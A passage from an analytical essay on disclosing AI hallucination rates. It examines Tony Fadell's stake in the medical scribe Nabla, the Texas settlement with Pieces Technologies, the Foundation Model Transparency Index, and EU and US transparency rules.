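When Fadell told Newcomer that specialised models were the answer, he named Nabla as an example and said he was an investor. He had invested before his public campaign began. Cathay Innovation (2024), the venture capital firm that led Nabla's $24 million funding round, listed him among the company's investors on 8 January 2024, more than nine months before he spoke at TechCrunch Disrupt. In June 2025 Nabla (2025) named Build Collective as an existing investor in a further $70 million round and said that 85,000 clinicians were using its product.

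Insight Partners reports that none of the companies Fadell backs is an "off-the-shelf" LLM applied to a new market. The distinction is less clear for Nabla. According to a headline on Cathay Innovation's website, Nabla built its product on GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, and then turned to open-source models, which it planned to adapt. In October 2024 its transcription still relied on Whisper, another general-purpose OpenAI model. Nabla's specialisation lay largely in the extra training and checks it added to models like these.

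Nabla said it knew Whisper could hallucinate and was dealing with the problem. Nabla's chief technology officer, Martin Raison, said the company had trained its version of Whisper further on medical language, according to Tom's Hardware. Nabla also requires clinicians to edit and approve each note. But it deletes the audio to protect patients' privacy, so nobody can check a note against what the patient said. "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth," said William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer.

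A reader of Tom's Hardware objected that Nabla's adapted version of Whisper is a different program, and that nobody had shown it to hallucinate in medical use. Another replied that this was partly because the recordings had been deleted. Both were right. Whisper's error rates don't automatically apply to Nabla's version, but deleting the recordings makes errors hard to find, so the lack of documented errors isn't evidence that there are few.

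Clinicians' approval also offers limited protection against errors. Nabla (2024) relayed its users' claim that only 5% of notes needed adjusting. That figure measures how often doctors change notes, and a doctor who skims a note can miss errors. In one of the audits that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians working unaided found errors in far fewer notes than an automated reviewer did, so the share of notes with errors could be much higher than 5%. Tom's Hardware suggests that doctors have a better chance of catching errors if they read the note while the patient is still in the room, because both of them remember what was said.

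Fadell's stake gives him a reason to favour narrow medical tools over general chatbots, so his word is not enough to show that specialised models don't hallucinate. The 90% figure adds to this concern if it came from the Associated Press investigation, because that was a warning about software used by a company he had invested in, and he applied it to ChatGPT. Nothing suggests that he did this on purpose.

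Fadell's stake in Nabla doesn't affect the claims that LLMs hallucinate and that buyers lack figures on how often, since the evidence for both comes from other people. His call for transparency may even go against his interests. A rule that covered medical scribes would require Nabla to replace its 5% adjustment rate with a measured error rate, which would help the company only if that rate was low.

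## What disclosure would require and what the law already asks

Fadell proposed government rules on transparency about data and errors, and something like LinkedIn for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a business. According to Recall's summary of his 2024 talk, each profile would list an agent's training data, limitations and possible biases, so that a company could read it before "hiring" the agent. No account of his remarks includes a measure of error, a rate that would be too high, or a body to enforce the rules.

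The LinkedIn comparison also points to a weakness in the idea. People write their own LinkedIn profiles, so employers discount them and phone a former boss. Unless someone else checked an agent's profile, the buyer would be relying on the seller's own description. A list of training data and limitations wouldn't give the buyer an error rate either.

### What an error disclosure would have to state

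Fadell's own figure shows how easily an error rate can become ambiguous. Slashdot wrote that 90% of patient reports contained hallucinations, while Recall wrote that 90% of doctors who used ChatGPT to write reports encountered them. A doctor who found a hallucination in one of a thousand reports would count toward Recall's 90%, but only that one report would count toward Slashdot's.

A usable disclosure would have to state at least seven things. The table fills them in for an imaginary medical scribe.

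| Item | What the seller might state |
|---|---|
| Task | Drafting notes from recorded consultations in English |
| Unit | 1.5% of sentences, and 28% of notes, contain a hallucination |
| Test set | 500 consultations from three clinics, giving 15,000 sentences, with no overlap with the training data |
| Abstentions | The scribe marked 2% of statements "unclear" instead of guessing |
| Severity | 60 of the 225 hallucinations, and 150 omissions, could change a diagnosis or treatment |
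| Model version | Version 3.2, with the same instructions and settings that customers get, in September 2026 |
| Tester | Two doctors from a university hospital, whom the seller paid |

The disclosure has to report omissions, or a seller could lower its hallucination rate by making the notes shorter. The version it lists has to include the model's instructions, because Asgari and colleagues found that the same model can hallucinate six times as often with one setup as with another.

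The size of the test matters too. With 500 notes, a measured rate of 28% means that the true rate is probably between 24% and 32%. Measuring rare errors requires far larger tests. If a tester checks *n* notes and finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that errors affect fewer than one note in 100,000, a tester would have to check about 300,000 notes and find no errors, which would take 10,000 hours at two minutes a note.

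### The Pieces Technologies settlement

One company, Pieces Technologies of Dallas, did advertise a rate that low. It sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment, and it claimed "critical" and "severe" hallucination rates of less than 0.001%, or one in 100,000, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). At least four major Texas hospitals used the product. The company had recently announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

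Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, announced a settlement with Pieces on 18 September 2024, about six weeks before Fadell's talk. His investigators had concluded that the company's accuracy claims "were likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. The state's law against deceptive trade practices allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid nothing.

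Instead, Pieces accepted a set of duties for five years. Whenever it advertises a measure of accuracy, it must define the measure and explain the calculation. It must also tell customers what kinds of data and models it used, what the product is for, what risks it knows of, and which misuses make errors more likely. These disclosures are close to Fadell's agent profile, but they add an explanation of how the company calculated its error rate. Paxton sounded like Fadell when he said that companies selling AI for risky uses had a duty to be open about its limits, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*.

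Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It told The HIPAA Journal that the agreement didn't mention the safety of its products and dealt only with how it reported hallucinations, which it graded by severity. It added that the industry had no common system for grading hallucinations in such summaries. No court decided who was right, and the accounts of the settlement don't include a corrected rate.

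Pieces' claim is hard to judge because it doesn't give a unit. If Pieces counted whole summaries, its rate would mean at most 54 bad summaries among 5.4 million. If it counted sentences, and each summary had about 30, the limit would be about 1,600 bad sentences. Asgari and colleagues found 84 major hallucinations in 12,999 sentences, about 650 times the maximum rate Pieces claims. They tested different software and may have used a looser definition of a serious error, so this doesn't prove Pieces wrong, but a claim so far from other results needs a published method.

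The case partly complicates Fadell's argument, because Pieces gave hospitals a figure without any law requiring it, and Texas could challenge that figure under an ordinary consumer-protection law. But Texas could do so only because Pieces had published the figure. A rival that said only that its summaries "may contain errors" would have given investigators much less to work with. If the law punishes sellers for false figures but doesn't require them to publish accurate ones, their safest course is to publish no figure at all.

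### What developers disclose voluntarily

Altman has spoken publicly about ChatGPT's unreliability, so on hallucination he is a poor target for Fadell's jab, which implied that people who sell LLMs aren't honest about them. Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in 2022, Altman wrote that it was a mistake to rely on it for anything important. In 2023 he said he trusted its answers least of anybody. In June 2025, on OpenAI's podcast, he said he was surprised by how much people trust it, given that it hallucinates.

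OpenAI has also published unflattering figures, including that o4-mini got 75% of SimpleQA questions wrong. Its system card for GPT-5 gave error rates for both single claims and whole responses. A company determined to hide hallucination probably wouldn't have published these numbers. The fairer complaint is that developers choose which tests to report, and a hospital can't judge from a score on obscure trivia how a product will handle its notes.

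The broadest survey of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 kinds of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell partly because the researchers included new companies and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), set stricter standards for several items. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed voluntarily. AI21 Labs, for example, reported its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

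None of the 100 items is specifically about hallucination. The nearest ones cover whether a developer publishes tests of its model's capabilities and risks, and whether outsiders could repeat them. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish results but say too little about their methods. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the answers can score well without being reliable, so buyers can't trust a good score on its own.

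The index gives some support to the idea that business customers can get information without a law. Its three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, though Amazon, which the researchers put in the same category, finished in the middle group. However, the researchers don't expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the topics where it is weak. This forecast is the best support so far for the step missing from Fadell's argument, that sellers won't disclose enough unless required to. But it is about transparency in general, and the index doesn't measure whether hospitals or banks can get error rates privately when they ask.

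### What the law requires

Several laws and proposals now deal with transparency in AI, but most of them don't ask for error rates.

| Law or proposal | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy levels and the metrics used | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, and a public summary of training data | Applied from August 2025 |
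| US federal rule on health-record software | Information on how developers built and tested predictive tools | Applied from January 2025; the government proposed withdrawing the requirement in December 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Reports on the largest models, mainly about catastrophic risks | Applied from January 2026 |
| California's training-data law, AB 2013 | A public summary of the data used to build generative AI | Applied from January 2026 |
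| New York bill on generative AI | An on-screen notice that output may be inaccurate | Introduced in 2025 |

The EU's rule for high-risk systems comes closest to what Fadell wanted. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires sellers to declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions for use. Article 13 requires them to describe circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. But "accuracy" can mean many things. The seller of an AI medical scribe could declare the share of spoken words it transcribes correctly, which wouldn't tell a doctor how often it adds things nobody said.

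The EU has also postponed the rule. It was due to apply in August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready, so companies couldn't be sure how to show that they complied. Pieces had made a similar point in Texas about hallucinations, and a law could require companies to report a hallucination rate long before there is an agreed way to measure it.

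The rule will have gaps even after those dates. Systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although Cooley notes that those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The rule may not cover medical scribes at all, because writing up consultations isn't on the list of sensitive uses and software that only drafts notes may not count as a medical device. The product in Fadell's most alarming example could therefore be sold in Europe without a declared error rate.

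The delay didn't affect the EU's separate rules for general-purpose models, which already apply. Developers must tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do. That resembles Fadell's agent profile, but the information goes to the company that makes the scribe, and the hospital that buys the scribe may never see it. The part that developers must publish is a summary of their training data, which contains no error rates.

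In the United States, the federal rule on health-record software came closest to Fadell's profile. It requires developers of certified software to show users how they trained and validated the predictive tools they supply, and how those tools perform. A scribe that only writes notes might fall outside this rule too, because it doesn't clearly make a prediction or recommendation. The government proposed withdrawing these requirements as other evidence showed that such information is hard to get. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI.

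Neither California law requires disclosure of a hallucination rate. New York's bill deals directly with errors, but it would mostly require the small notices that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already display. Users would still not learn how often the errors occur.

### Objections and other remedies

One objection to mandatory error rates is that no single number can describe a model that people use for everything from recipes to tax advice. That objection holds for ChatGPT but is much weaker for an AI medical scribe, which has one main task that testers can reproduce. A sensible rule would place most of the burden of disclosure on whoever sells a product for a particular use. The developer of the underlying model could report results on a range of tasks and state clearly that they don't carry over to others.

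Developers might also tune their models to whichever test the law chose. Accuracy tests already give them a reason to reward guessing, and a test that counted only wrong answers would instead push them toward models that decline too many questions. Publishing how many questions a model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined would reveal when it declined too often. An independent tester could also keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. Neither measure would stop tuning completely, but a developer that tuned its model to a large, changing set of realistic consultations would probably end up with a better scribe.

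Figures also go out of date quickly. Most of the clips that had made Whisper invent text in spring 2023 no longer did so by that December. A dated figure for a named version is still useful if the seller has to repeat the test after major updates. The cost of retesting is a more serious problem, especially for small companies, because doctors' time is expensive and an automated checker makes its own errors. Regulators could limit the cost by requiring new tests only for uses where a mistake could do serious harm.

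Fadell was mostly talking about disclosure to business buyers, and a hospital can have one person read the figures on behalf of thousands of patients. One Slashdot reader imagined a patient who had to accept ten pages of legal terms for each of the hundreds of products in an operation, and who died before reaching the end. That is a fair criticism of disclosure to patients.

A harder problem is that warnings can protect the seller. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl read in ChatGPT's output that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon found that the claim was false and didn't publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, partly because OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong made it less reasonable for a reader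 to take the output as fact. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that the claim had harmed him.

A seller could use a published error rate in the same way, arguing that the hospital knew the risk when it bought the product. But the ruling depended heavily on the fact that the reader had seen the warnings and didn't believe the output. A patient harmed by a false allergy in their notes may never have seen a warning. A measured rate could also help that patient in court by showing that the seller knew about the problem or that the product did worse than advertised. Legislators could settle the matter by stating that disclosure is no defence against a negligence claim.

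Some people would rather rely on lawsuits than on disclosure. Liability gives sellers a reason to reduce errors as well as report them, and nobody has to choose an official test. But someone who sues has to show what went wrong. If an AI scribe has deleted the recording, as Nabla's does, a patient may be unable to prove that the software invented a symptom. Lawsuits would work better if sellers had to measure errors and keep some of the evidence.

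Others want these systems tested before the public depends on them. Another Slashdot reader pointed out that people whose decisions can kill have faced years of evaluation, by everyone from schoolteachers to medical boards, and asked what AI has to compare with that. Independent testing would answer much of this concern. It would also address the weakness in Fadell's LinkedIn idea, which is that sellers would describe themselves. According to Wan and colleagues, only some developers currently let outsiders assess their models before release.

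Requiring approval before sale would go further than disclosure, because a regulator could keep a product off the market if it made too many mistakes. According to Insight Partners, some of the companies Fadell has invested in have medical imaging products approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, while others handle clinical documentation, which generally doesn't need such approval. Extending the requirement to scribes would protect patients more directly than a published error rate, but regulators would have to decide how many errors are too many and review products whose underlying models can change several times a year. Disclosure is easier to introduce because it lets buyers decide what error rate is acceptable, but it protects patients only if hospitals are willing to turn down products with high rates.
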